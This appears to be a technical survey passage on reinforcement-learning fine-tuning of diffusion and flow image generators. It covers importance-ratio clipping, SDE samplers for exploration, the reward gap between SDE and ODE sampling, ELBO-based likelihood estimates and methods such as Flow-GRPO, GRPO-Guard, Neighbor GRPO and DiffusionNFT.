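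### Constant noise does not guarantee varied images

The entropy of the Gaussian, a measure of its randomness, is $\frac{D}{2}\log(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2)$, and training does not change it. A language model's entropy can fall to zero, and the model then gives the same answer every time. A diffusion model's outputs can also lose their variety, even though the entropy of each step is fixed, because the later steps remove most of the noise that the earlier ones added.

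Two runs might differ by 1 in one value of the array shortly before the end. If the means of the remaining draws preserve 90% of that difference, the finished images differ by 0.9 in that value. If training changes the network so that the means preserve only 1%, the images differ by 0.01, even though the sampler adds as much noise as before. In the extreme case, the network predicts the same clean picture from every noisy one, and every run ends at that picture.

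Something like this happens in practice. After Flow-GRPO training with PickScore as the reward, Wang, Liang and colleagues found nearly identical faces in images made from different random seeds. They also found that even at the noisiest steps, the clean image predicted by an overtrained model already had a simple, uniform layout with little besides the main subjects, such as a dog and a table.

### The importance ratio in 16,384 dimensions

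Since the spread is fixed, two versions of a model differ at a given step only in their means, and the KL divergence between their policies has a simple closed form:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\|\mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

A language model's KL for one token is also exactly computable, by summing over the vocabulary. The Gaussian version needs only the two means and has the same value in both directions. (Whether charging for it at every step leads to the tilted distribution is a separate question.)

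The importance ratio depends on the means too. *NormGuard* (2026) writes it as the exponential of a difference between two squared distances. If the old model drew the image with noise $\xi$, and $\Delta\mu = \mu_\theta - \mu_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the shift since then, the logarithm simplifies to

$$\log \rho_t = \frac{\Delta\mu \cdot \xi}{\sigma_t} - \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}.$$

The first term is random with mean zero, and the second is minus the KL divergence between the old and new policies. With $\lambda = \|\Delta\mu\|^2/\sigma_t^2$, the log-ratio is normally distributed with mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$.

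If an update shifts every coordinate of the mean by $0.01\,\sigma_t$, or 1% of the standard deviation of the noise the sampler adds at that step, then $\lambda = 16{,}384 \times 0.01^2 \approx 1.64$, and the log-ratio has a mean of −0.82 and a standard deviation of 1.28. The median ratio is 0.44, and moving the log-ratio one standard deviation down or up gives ratios of 0.12 and 1.59. Only about 10% of samples would fall between 0.8 and 1.2, the range in which PPO with its usual setting does not clip the ratio. For comparison, when a language model raises a token's probability from 10% to 11%, the ratio is 1.1.

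The problem grows quickly with the size of the shift. At $0.05\,\sigma_t$ per coordinate, the log ratio has mean −20.5 and standard deviation 6.4. *OP-GRPO* (2026), which reuses images from much earlier versions of the model to save sampling, reports that ratios against those versions become extremely large or small, and that clipping then discards a large share of the samples. It corrects for the age of a sample with a separate factor for the whole trajectory. The clipped ratio still compares the current model with the one before the latest updates, so clipping still depends on how far those updates have moved the model.

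### Why DDPO clips at 0.0001

DDPO's clip range of 0.0001 is 2,000 times narrower than PPO's 0.2. Training can work with such a setting because the released code averages the log-densities of the coordinates instead of summing them, as the formula for a joint density requires. This PyTorch version may not have produced the paper's results, but Black's credit and the size of the clip range both suggest that the original experiments averaged as well. Wu and colleagues note that Flow-GRPO also averages.

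Averaging divides the log-ratio by 16,384. In the example, its mean becomes about −0.00005 and its standard deviation about 0.00008. A clip range of 0.2 would never affect ratios this close to 1. With a range of 0.0001, about 26% of ratios fall below the lower limit and 3% above the upper one. The limits of 0.9999 and 1.0001 correspond to true ratios of 0.19 and 5.1, so DDPO's clipping at each step is looser than PPO's.

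A clip range chosen for one model may also be wrong for another. If every coordinate moves by the same fraction of the noise, the averaged log-ratio has a negative mean that doesn't depend on $D$ and a standard deviation proportional to $1/\sqrt{D}$. Doubling both the width and the height of the latent array therefore halves the standard deviation without changing the mean.

Averaging also makes the ratio's mean fall below 1. Over the old model's samples, the true ratio has a mean of exactly 1, because a few large ratios make up for many small ones. Averaging replaces the true ratio with its 16,384th root, which compresses the large values.

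### Ratios that fall below one

*Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) explains that clipping stops updates from good images only when the ratio is above the upper limit, and updates from bad images only when it is below the lower limit. If nearly all ratios are below 1, clipping restrains only the updates from bad images.

Wang, Liang and colleagues found this in Flow-GRPO, which converts the flow model's deterministic sampler into one with Gaussian steps. During training, no ratios exceeded the upper limit at any step. Many fell below the lower limit, but only at the last step, where the noise is weakest. They concluded that updates towards high-scoring images were not being limited, and that this was why the reward kept rising while image quality collapsed.

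They attribute the shift to the squared term in the Gaussian log-ratio and call it a key distinction from language models, which is only partly right. The average log-ratio is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative for any two different policies, including token policies. With images, thousands of tiny shifts add up in a single decision, and averaging then removes the large ratios that would have balanced the small ones.

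Their method, GRPO-Guard, replaces the log-ratio with

$$\log \hat\rho_t = \sigma_t\left(\log\rho_t + \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2}\right) = \Delta\mu\cdot\xi.$$

Adding the KL term moves the average back to zero, and multiplying by $\sigma_t$ removes the direct dependence on the noise level. The method also divides each step's loss by the length of the time step, which reduced the variation in gradient size from about 20-fold to about 2.5-fold.

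The experiments trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and FLUX.1-dev, two flow models with public weights, without a KL penalty. The baseline for FLUX.1-dev was DanceGRPO, a method closely related to Flow-GRPO. To detect reward hacking, the team averaged the scores from three image-quality scorers not used in training, scaled so that the original model scored 1. Each cell below lists the baseline first, then GRPO-Guard.

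| Model and baseline | Reward in training | Score on that reward | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | GenEval | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.84 / 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | PickScore | 23.1 / 23.3 | 1.16 / 1.20 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO | Legible text | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.88 / 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | GenEval | 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.88 / 1.02 |
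| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | Legible text | 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.96 / 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard preserved more image quality than the baselines at nearly the same reward in all five cases, although quality after training Stable Diffusion on GenEval was still 11% below the original. Some of the benefit might come from smaller updates, since GRPO-Guard used a learning rate of 0.0001 or 0.0002 and the baselines used 0.0003. But an experiment that added the components one at a time supports the team's explanation. Correcting the mean alone considerably slowed the loss of quality on the text task, and equalising the spread slowed it further.

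### Predicting the ratio instead of repairing it

In *λ-Controlled GRPO*, Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026) start from a normal distribution for the log-ratio, with mean $-\lambda/2$ and variance $\lambda$. The old and new means are available during training, so calculating $\lambda$ takes almost no computation. They first checked the formula on a small test model with a file-size reward. At the last step, the predicted and measured average log-ratios (in the averaged form) were both −0.0027. The formula was less accurate for the variance, which was 2.2 times the predicted value.

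In this test, the average log-ratio was three to five standard deviations below zero, depending on whether the measured or predicted variance is used. Almost no ratio could therefore exceed 1, which is consistent with the absence of clipping at the upper limit in Flow-GRPO. Without averaging, $\lambda$ would have been about 89 and the median ratio about $10^{-19}$.

Their method subtracts the predicted mean from the log-ratio, divides by the predicted standard deviation to get a standardised value $z$, and then uses

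$$\tilde\rho = \exp\left(\delta z - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2\right),$$

where $\delta$ is the clip range. This gives the ratio an average of 1 and about the same spread at every step. It also has a cost that the clipped formula hides. Dividing by the predicted spread cancels the size of the update, so a large update and a small one produce nearly the same distribution of $z$, and clipping can no longer tell them apart. A separate weight has to limit the size. It reduces the gradient at any step where $\lambda/D$ exceeds a budget $\tau$, by the factor $\sqrt{\tau D/\lambda}$.

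The new method's gains over GRPO-Guard's ratio normalisation were small. On 762 held-out prompts that asked Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for difficult text, it got the text exactly right in 14.4% of images, compared with 13.0% for GRPO-Guard. The average $\lambda/D$ in the late steps was about 0.0003 against a budget of 0.01, so the weight probably had little effect here and most of the gain came from the recalibrated ratio. With PickScore as the reward, the new method won on 61% of prompts. On FLUX.1-dev, it matched ordinary Flow-GRPO on PickScore (0.8429 against 0.8430), and its lead on text was within the margin of error. All three methods performed about equally on GenEval. Each method had only one training run on FLUX.

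Another option is to stop using the ratio to decide when an update has gone too far. In the worked example, the KL divergence is 0.82 for every sample, but ratios of 0.12 and 1.59 are both ordinary. The same update can therefore be clipped for one image and not for another, only because the sampler drew different noise. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) makes this objection and uses the exact KL divergence instead. A smaller change is to replace the ratio with the log-ratio in the training formula. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* cites a finding by Lee and Ye that this gives less variable estimates for diffusion models.

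### Choosing the shape of the noise

Training cannot change the spread of the Gaussian, but whoever designs the sampler can, and the choice affects how strongly the policy reacts to a change in the network. Wu and colleagues studied this for flow models that make an image in only four steps, where each step covers a wide range of noise levels. With time running from 1 to 0 again, a step from $t$ to $s$ has the form

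$$x_s = (1-s)\,\hat x_0 + k\,\hat\epsilon + f\,\xi, \qquad k^2 + f^2 = s^2.$$

Here $\hat x_0$ and $\hat\epsilon$ are the clean image and the noise that the network infers from $x_t$. The sampler keeps some of the inferred noise ($k$) and adds some fresh noise ($f$), and the condition on the right fixes the total. An earlier method, Flow-CPS, sets $f = s\sin(\pi\phi/2)$ and uses one value of $\phi$, found by trial and error, for all steps.

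If training changes the network's velocity prediction by $\Delta v$, the KL divergence between the old and new policies is

$$\mathrm{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,G^2\,\|\Delta v\|^2, \qquad G = \frac{t(1-s) - (1-t)\,k}{f}.$$

Adding more fresh noise makes a given shift of the mean smaller relative to the noise. But it also leaves less inferred noise, which makes the mean shift further. The best compromise is $k = s^2(1-t)/\big(t(1-s)\big)$. For a step from 0.75 to 0.5, this gives $k \approx 0.17$, $f \approx 0.47$ and $G^2 = 0.5$. Flow-CPS with $\phi = 0.3$ has $G^2 \approx 1.35$, so the same change in the network produces 2.7 times as much KL divergence as it would at the best compromise. With $\phi = 0.7$, it produces only about 2% more.

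That small excess may partly explain why $\phi = 0.7$ was the best of the four Flow-CPS settings tested. Wu and colleagues trained a four-step version of the image generator Qwen-Image with HPSv3, a reward model of human preference. Their method, Geo-FSRL, raised the score from 12.17 to 14.05, compared with 13.90 for the best Flow-CPS setting and 13.62 for Flow-GRPO. Geo-FSRL and Flow-CPS also used weights that evened out the size of the gradient across steps. Without those weights in the policy gradient, Geo-FSRL scored 13.61 and Flow-CPS 13.69, so the better-shaped noise did not help on its own. In a blind comparison of 20 image pairs, five people gave Geo-FSRL 58% of their overall votes against Flow-CPS, but the test was too small to settle whether the difference is visible.

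## How can a model explore when its sampler has no randomness?

Flow matching models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 normally add no noise after the start, so a policy gradient has no random steps whose probabilities it can adjust. *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore switches to a random sampler during training.

### Deterministic transitions and deterministic samplers

A deterministic sampler removes the policy's random choice, because a given noisy image and prompt can lead to only one next image. Deterministic transitions alone, which text and image generation share, don't prevent exploration, because the policy still makes a random choice.

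Different starting noise still produces different images with different rewards, but it contributes nothing to DDPO's gradient because the weights don't affect it. The later steps don't help either, because their Gaussians become infinitely narrow as $\sigma_t$ shrinks to zero. Any update that moves the mean then leaves the old image with zero density, so the importance ratio drops to zero. The ODE does define a probability for the finished image, but computing it means tracking how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around each point, which Liu and colleagues rejected as requiring too much computation.

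A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, even when the user always takes the most likely one and gets the same answer every time. A developer can therefore turn sampling back on for training without changing the network. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, point out that training can also make a language model less certain where that helps, because the network computes the whole distribution. In contrast, Flow-GRPO's noise level is a fixed setting, so the model can't widen its search on a prompt where every attempt fails. The speech model F5R-TTS does predict both the mean and the variance of its velocity, but Liu and colleagues note that this requires retraining the original model.

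### Turning the ODE into an SDE

With time running from 1 (noise) to 0 (image), a flow model follows

$$dx_t = v_\theta(x_t,t,c)\,dt,$$

where $dt$ is negative during generation. Adding noise to each step and changing nothing else would spoil the result, since the image at time $t$ would be noisier than the network expects. Take a single value that follows a standard normal distribution, with variance 1. Adding noise with variance 0.1 raises the total to 1.1. To keep it at 1, the sampler also has to pull the value back towards the centre.

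The strength of the pull depends on the score, $\nabla \log p_t(x_t)$, which is the direction in which the density of noisy images rises fastest. The Fokker-Planck equation describes how a density changes when its points drift and receive random kicks. In it, the kicks contribute

$$\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot\left(\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\,p_t\,\nabla\log p_t\right).$$

This is exactly the effect of moving every point away from the dense regions at a speed of $\frac{\sigma_t^2}{2}\nabla\log p_t$. Moving every point the other way at the same speed cancels it, and the result is the SDE

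$$dx_t = v_\theta\,dt + \sigma_t\,dw - \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma_t^2\,\nabla\log p_t(x_t)\,dt,$$

where $dw$ stands for the random kicks. Since $dt$ is negative, the minus sign moves points towards higher density. The distribution of images at every time $t$ therefore stays the same as under the ODE.

For the standard normal value, the score is $-x$, and the correction for noise with variance 0.1 multiplies the value by 0.95. The new variance is $0.95^2 + 0.1 = 1.0025$. Ten steps with noise of variance 0.01 each would give a final variance of 1.0002. The correction cancels the added variance exactly only when the steps are infinitely small.

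The score needs no extra network. A flow model's velocity implies an estimate of the noise in the image, $\hat\epsilon = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$, and the score is $-\hat\epsilon/t$. Substituting this and taking steps of length $\Delta t$ gives Flow-GRPO's update:

$$x_{t-\Delta t} = x_t - \left[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\right]\Delta t + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}\;\xi, \qquad \xi\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

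Everything before the last term is the mean, and $\sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$ is the standard deviation, so each step is again a Gaussian draw with a computable density. The correction removes some of the noise the network has inferred, and the last term replaces it with fresh noise. In the earlier example, a pixel had a value of 0.2 and a velocity of −1.2 halfway through generation. An ODE step of 0.1 takes it to 0.32. With $\sigma_t = 0.7$, the SDE instead draws the new value from a Gaussian with mean 0.34 and standard deviation 0.22.

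Flow-GRPO sets $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, where the constant $a$ is the noise level. With $a = 0.7$, $\sigma_t$ is 2.1 at $t = 0.9$, 0.7 at $t = 0.5$ and 0.23 at $t = 0.1$, so most of the randomness comes early. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Precise*, later gave a reason for this shape. They measured progress by the ratio of signal to noise in the image. At every $t$, the correction term adds $a^2/2$ times the progress that the ordinary velocity makes, and the fresh noise then undoes that addition. With $a = 0.7$ the extra share is about a quarter. A much larger share would magnify the network's prediction errors, and this schedule keeps it constant from start to finish. (The memoryless schedule, which matters for the KL penalty, has the same shape with $a = \sqrt{2}$.)

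### What Flow-GRPO achieved

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with 24 images per prompt and $a = 0.7$, using 10 denoising steps in training and 40 in evaluation. They trained a separate model for each task. For GenEval, an object detector checked the images and gave partial credit, so an image with three giraffes instead of four earned 0.75. For legible text, GPT-4o wrote 20,000 training prompts asking for a sign with particular words on it, and the reward fell with every wrong character.

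| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| GenEval, position of objects | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| GenEval, right colour on each of two objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Legible text | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 20 object classes absent from training | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Counting 5 or 6 objects after training on 2 to 4 | 0.13 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval. The last two rows show that the GenEval-trained model generalized beyond its training prompts, although it still failed on most of the larger counts. On T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark with different objects and relations, it improved in six of seven categories and fell from 0.734 to 0.724 on texture. Flow-GRPO also did much better than DPO, reward-weighted regression and imitation of the best image in each group, including versions of these methods that periodically collected new images.

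Zhang and Liu tested how much of the GenEval gain could be matched by sampling the original model several times. They generated 32 images for each of 553 prompts that Flow-GRPO had not trained on, and counted an image as correct only if it showed exactly the requested number of each object. For single objects, pairs of objects, counting and colours, one image from the trained model was correct as often as the best of 4 to 10 images from the original. Training had mostly made the model produce correct images more often for prompts it could already get right, and picking the best of several images from the original model would have had much the same effect.

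On spatial relations, by contrast, the original model placed the objects correctly in 16% of images and the trained model in 94%. On 31 of the 100 relation prompts, such as "a cup left of an umbrella", the original never succeeded in 32 attempts, while the trained model succeeded 93% of the time. Zhang and Liu attribute this to the shared weights, through which successes on some relation prompts teach the model to follow relation words in general. Black and colleagues explained the dolphins on bikes in much the same way. The explanation also fits the model's failure on "a purple bear". The original model drew a toy every time, which the detector classed as a teddy bear, and no other prompt could correct that interpretation. The score on this prompt was still zero after training.

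### How much noise is enough?

Liu and colleagues varied the noise level $a$ on the text task. The reward rose slowly with $a = 0.1$. Raising $a$ to 0.7 sped up learning, but raising it further to 1.0 didn't help. Much stronger noise degraded the images so badly that every reward was zero and training failed.

They attribute the slow progress at low noise to a lack of exploration, meaning that the model tries too few different outputs. But a lack of variety in the images can't be the whole explanation. With very small steps, the SDE gives the same distribution of images for any $a$, so a group of images that start from different noise is about as varied at $a = 0.1$ as at $a = 0.7$. At low $a$, however, the starting noise determines almost everything about each image, so differences in reward carry very little information about the small random choices made later, which are the only ones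 that a policy gradient can reinforce.

The upper limit has a clearer cause. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, calculated how much noise is in the image after one step of Flow-GRPO's update. It should be $t - \Delta t$, but it is

$$\sqrt{(t-\Delta t)^2 + \frac{(\sigma_t\,\Delta t)^2}{t} + \left(\frac{\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t}{2t}\right)^2}.$$

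This is the same leftover variance as in the standard normal example. With ten equal steps and $a = 0.7$, the step from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves a noise level of 0.87 instead of 0.8. The last step, from 0.1 to 0, leaves 0.08 in an image that should have no noise. The reward model therefore scores visibly noisy images, and Wang and Yu found that models of aesthetics or human preference often rank such images wrongly.

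Liu and colleagues had noticed the effect and thought it harmless. At 40 steps their ODE and SDE images looked the same, while at 10 the colours drifted and fine detail blurred. They argued that GRPO only compares images within a group, so poor images can still provide a useful signal. Their results support this, but models learn faster with better samplers. With Wang and Yu's remedy, Flow-CPS, which fixes the total of old and new noise at each step, training converged faster and reached higher scores on preference rewards, while on rewards from object detectors the final score was about the same.

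Flow-CPS produces images that vary less than they should, because it builds each step on the network's average guess at the clean image, which discards the remaining uncertainty. Taking more steps doesn't remove the error, because Flow-CPS replaces the same share of the noise however short the step is. Precise, the sampler from Zou and colleagues, keeps the formula but shrinks the replaced share with the step length, so it approaches the true SDE as steps get shorter. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, its average error over one step was 0.048, against 0.485 for a step of the Flow-GRPO type. When Zou and colleagues trained the model on three rewards at once with 10 denoising steps, PickScore reached 23.24 with Flow-GRPO's sampler, 23.67 with Flow-CPS and 23.75 with Precise. Removing the excess noise accounts for most of Precise's gain over Flow-GRPO's sampler, though each method had only one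 training run and no people judged the images.

*Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) introduces randomness in another way. Its sampler follows the ODE past the target noise level to a lower one, then adds fresh noise to return to the target. This re-randomises the fine detail not yet generated and keeps the coarser structure.

### Training with noise, generating without it

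After training, users normally go back to the ODE, which is faster and gives repeatable images. Nothing guarantees that the ODE's images will have improved too. The SDE's correction term cancels the noise only if the score computed from the velocity is the true score of the images at time $t$. Imitation training makes this approximately true. Reward training changes the velocity to improve the SDE's finished images, but it doesn't keep the velocity consistent with the intermediate distributions.

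Sheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF*, call the difference in average reward between the two samplers the reward gap, $\Delta_\eta$. The noise scale $\eta$ is 0 for the ODE and 1 for the standard diffusion sampler. Over a time interval of length 1, they proved that

$$\Delta_\eta \le L_r\, C\, \max(\eta,\eta^2)\,\sqrt{1+A}.$$

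$L_r$ limits how fast the reward can change between nearby images, $A$ limits the average squared size of the score, and $C$ depends on the noise schedule and on how sharply the network responds to its input. The gap therefore grows at most with the square of the noise scale once $\eta$ exceeds 1. The formula cannot predict the gap of a real model because nobody has values for the constants. It also allows a gap for a perfectly trained model before any reward training, where the true gap is zero.

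In one simple case, the data are a single normally distributed number, the reward is highest at 1, and training can only shift the mean. The gap is then at most about $1/(2T)$ for one type of diffusion process and $e^{-T^2}/2$ for another, where $T$ is the length of the process. Both bounds approach zero as $T$ grows.

For a realistic test, Sheng and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DDPO for 200 steps, using ImageReward as the reward. The original model scored 0.32 when sampled with the ODE.

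| Noise scale $\eta$ in training | ODE score | SDE score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| 1.2 | 0.92 | 1.03 |
| 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

Most of the improvement carried over to the ODE, and using somewhat more noise than standard helped. With PickScore as the reward, the three noise scales gave nearly equal results.

Sheng and colleagues tracked the gap over a longer run with PickScore as the reward. Measured with ImageReward, it fell from 0.160 before training to 0.020 after 1,400 training steps, then jumped to 0.564 when the reward collapsed at step 1,476. They conclude that the gap consistently narrows during training, but measured with PickScore, it moved between 0.09 and 0.18 with no clear trend. Because the gap existed before training, the finite number of sampling steps and the original network's errors must explain at least part of it.

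The SDE doesn't always score higher than the ODE. In a test on FLUX.1 with MixGRPO, which adds noise only within a moving window of steps, ImageReward scores were consistently higher with the pure ODE than with the mixed sampler. The gains from Flow-GRPO also remain without noise. Zhang and Liu ran Flow-GRPO's public GenEval model with an ODE sampler and the benchmark's usual scoring rule, and measured 0.94, compared with 0.64 for the original model.

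### Keeping the ODE and varying the start

Another way to avoid the mismatch is to train on ODE images in the first place. He, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Neighbor GRPO*, do this by creating a group of similar starting noises:

$$\epsilon^{(i)} = \sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;\epsilon^* + \kappa\,\delta^{(i)}, \qquad \delta^{(i)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0,I).$$

All images in the group share the base noise $\epsilon^*$, and $\kappa$ (written $\sigma$ in the paper) sets how far each image's starting noise is from it. The weights keep the total variance at 1, so each image still starts from standard Gaussian noise. DanceGRPO instead starts all images in a group from identical noise and relies on the SDE to make them differ.

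The method still needs a probability that depends on the weights. He and colleagues observed that a policy gradient on SDE samples pulls the point that the ODE would reach towards noisy samples with high rewards and pushes it away from those with low rewards. The same pull can act between neighbouring ODE trajectories. They pick one trajectory as the anchor and define an artificial policy under which it could leap to any trajectory $i$ in the group:

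$$\pi_\theta(i) = \frac{\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(i)} - x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2\big)}{\sum_{k}\exp\big(-\|x_t^{(k)} - x_t^{(\theta)}\|^2\big)}.$$

Here $x_t^{(\theta)}$ is the anchor's position under the current weights, and the other positions are fixed data. If image $i$ has a positive advantage, GRPO raises $\pi_\theta(i)$, which moves the anchor closer to that image, and a negative advantage moves the anchor away. No leap takes place in training or in use. The policy gradient is therefore computed for an invented process that stands in for the real sampler, and the paper shows only that this process approximately preserves the ODE's distribution.

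Dropping the SDE saves a lot of computation. One pass through the network at the anchor gives a training signal from the whole group, while the SDE methods need a pass for every image. The sampler can also use more accurate ODE solvers that need fewer steps. On FLUX.1-dev with 12 images per group, Neighbor GRPO took 45 seconds per training iteration with 8 denoising steps, compared with about 238 for DanceGRPO and MixGRPO. Some of that saving comes from updating the network at only 4 steps of each trajectory instead of the older methods' 14, which doesn't depend on the ODE. A version that sampled with 25 steps, used all 12 images as anchors and updated at 4 steps took 142 seconds.

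Both the 8-step model and MixGRPO were trained on HPSv2.1 and ImageReward. They tied on HPSv2.1 (0.366 each), and the 8-step model scored slightly higher on ImageReward (1.640 against 1.604). It also scored higher on UnifiedReward, which neither had trained on (3.334 against 3.257). He and colleagues report preference rates of 72% and 61% against the two baselines in a comparison by 46 people.

The size of the perturbation matters in the same way as Flow-GRPO's noise level. In a test with HPSv2.1 as the only reward, the score was 0.357 with $\kappa = 0.1$, 0.375 with 0.3, 0.379 with 0.5 and 0.364 with completely independent starts ($\kappa = 1$). He et al. recommend 0.3, which did better than 0.5 on two of the three measures not used in training.

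Other researchers change the source of randomness more thoroughly. Liu, He and Li describe two such methods. Smart-GRPO learns to favour starting noise that has led to high rewards, and GLASS Flows replaces each Gaussian step with a draw from a small flow model of its own. Some methods need no SDE because they estimate the probability of the finished image with the ELBO. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* still lists exploration as an open problem, because adding noise to the ODE gives up the straight paths that make flow models efficient. It suggests building exploration into the model, for example by learning a distribution over velocity fields.

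## What replaces the probability of a finished image, which a diffusion model cannot compute?

Policy gradients and DPO both use the probability that a model assigns to its own output. A language model can compute this probability exactly, but a diffusion model can't. Researchers instead use either the probability of the path the sampler took or a bound based on how well the network removes noise added to the finished image. This choice determines which samplers they can use in training and strongly affects how much computation training takes.

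### One path to a text, many paths to an image

Suppose that a language model has answered "dark blue" to the prompt "Name a colour". It wrote the tokens one after another, but once the text exists, the network can process all of it in a single pass. A mask hides the later tokens from each position, so each position gives the probability of the next token based only on the earlier ones. If these probabilities are 0.6 for "dark", 0.5 for "blue" and 0.9 for the end marker, the log-probability of the answer is

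$$\log 0.6 + \log 0.5 + \log 0.9 = -1.31,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 0.27. No other series of choices leads to the same text, so the sum is complete.

Suppose a toy image generator has one intermediate step and only three possible intermediate images, A, B and C. The probability of reaching a particular finished image is 0.10 through A, 0.03 through B and 0.08 through C, so the image's total probability is 0.21. In a real generator, this sum becomes the integral over trajectories described earlier, which nobody can compute exactly. For this reason, *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (2026) describes the log-ratio between two models as easy to compute for autoregressive language models and intractable for diffusion models. Diffusion language models, which can fill in their blanks in any order, have the same problem.

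### Two substitutes

The trajectory estimate adds up the Gaussian log-probabilities of the steps that the sampler took. With $t$ counting whole steps from $T$ down to 0,

$$\log p_\theta(x_0|c) \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t,c).$$

If the toy sampler went through A, the estimate is 0.10 instead of 0.21. DDPO and Flow-GRPO both use these step probabilities, so they have to store every intermediate image. They also need an SDE sampler, because the Gaussians have no width without added noise.

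The error does less damage in practice than in the toy example. The gradient of the image's true log-probability is the average of the log-probability gradients of all trajectories that end in that image, weighted by each trajectory's probability. The gradient from one sampled trajectory is therefore correct on average, but it varies a lot depending on which path is sampled. Flow-GRPO adds another approximation by clipping each step's importance ratio separately and adding the results, whereas the ratio for a whole trajectory is the product of its step ratios.

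The ELBO estimate discards the path and starts from the finished image. It draws a time $t$ between 0 and 1 and fresh noise $\epsilon$, mixes them into $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, and measures how well the network predicts the velocity:

$$\log p_\theta(x_0|c) \approx C - \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[w(t)\,\big\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c) - (\epsilon - x_0)\big\|^2\Big].$$

$C$ doesn't depend on the weights of the network, and $w(t)$ sets the importance of each noise level. The formula comes from writing the integral as an average over noisy versions of the image, with $q(x_{1:T}|x_0)$ as the distribution that results from adding noise to $x_0$:

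$$\log p_\theta(x_0|c) = \log \mathbb{E}_q\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)}{q(x_{1:T}|x_0)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T}|c)}{q(x_{1:T}|x_0)}\right].$$

The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality). Suppose that adding noise to the toy image leads to A, B and C equally often. The bound is then the average of $\log(0.10 \times 3)$, $\log(0.03 \times 3)$ and $\log(0.08 \times 3)$, which is −1.68. This corresponds to a probability of 0.19, close to the true 0.21. The gap would disappear if adding noise led to A, B and C as often as the generator's own paths to this image pass through them (48%, 14% and 38% of the time).

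A comparison of two versions of a model uses the same $t$ and $\epsilon$ for both. In the earlier pixel example, the correct velocity was −1.2. If the old model predicts −1.0 and the new one −1.1, the squared error falls from 0.04 to 0.01. With $w(t) = 1$, the estimated log-probability rises by 0.03, and the importance ratio is 1.03.

| | Trajectory estimate | ELBO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Images to store | Every intermediate image | Only the finished image |
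| Samplers | SDE only | Any |
| Main error | Randomness from using one path among many | The gap between the bound and the true value |

The gap between the bound and the true log-probability can change during training, so an update may raise the bound without making the image more probable. Estimates of the bound from a single $t$ and $\epsilon$ are also noisy. Averaging over more draws of $t$ and $\epsilon$ for the same image reduces that noise without requiring new images to be generated.

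### DiffusionNFT: rewards without a probability

*DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains directly on the squared error in the ELBO formula, without estimating a probability. The reward determines whether the network should move towards an image or away from it.

In each round, a slowly updated copy of the model makes 24 images per prompt. Each reward is compared with the average for its prompt and rescaled to a number $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. Training then adds fresh noise to the finished images and minimises

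$$r\,\|v^+ - v\|^2 + (1-r)\,\|v^- - v\|^2,$$

$$v^+ = v_{\mathrm{old}} + b\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}), \qquad v^- = v_{\mathrm{old}} - b\,(v_\theta - v_{\mathrm{old}}).$$

Here $v = \epsilon - x_0$ is the correct velocity, $v_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the prediction of the copy that made the images, and $b$ (written $\beta$ in the paper) controls the size of the change. The prediction $v^-$ is the reflection of $v^+$ through $v_{\mathrm{old}}$, so moving $v^-$ towards a bad image moves the network away from it.

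Suppose that $v_{\mathrm{old}} = -1.0$, the correct velocity is −1.2 and $b = 1$. With $r = 1$, the loss is lowest when the network predicts −1.2. With $r = 0$, the best prediction is −0.8, the same distance in the other direction. With $r = 0.5$ it is −1.0, so an average image changes nothing. Over many images, the best prediction is

$$v_\theta = v_{\mathrm{old}} + \frac{1}{b}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(2r-1)(v - v_{\mathrm{old}})\big],$$

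where the average covers all the images and noise that could have produced the same $x_t$.

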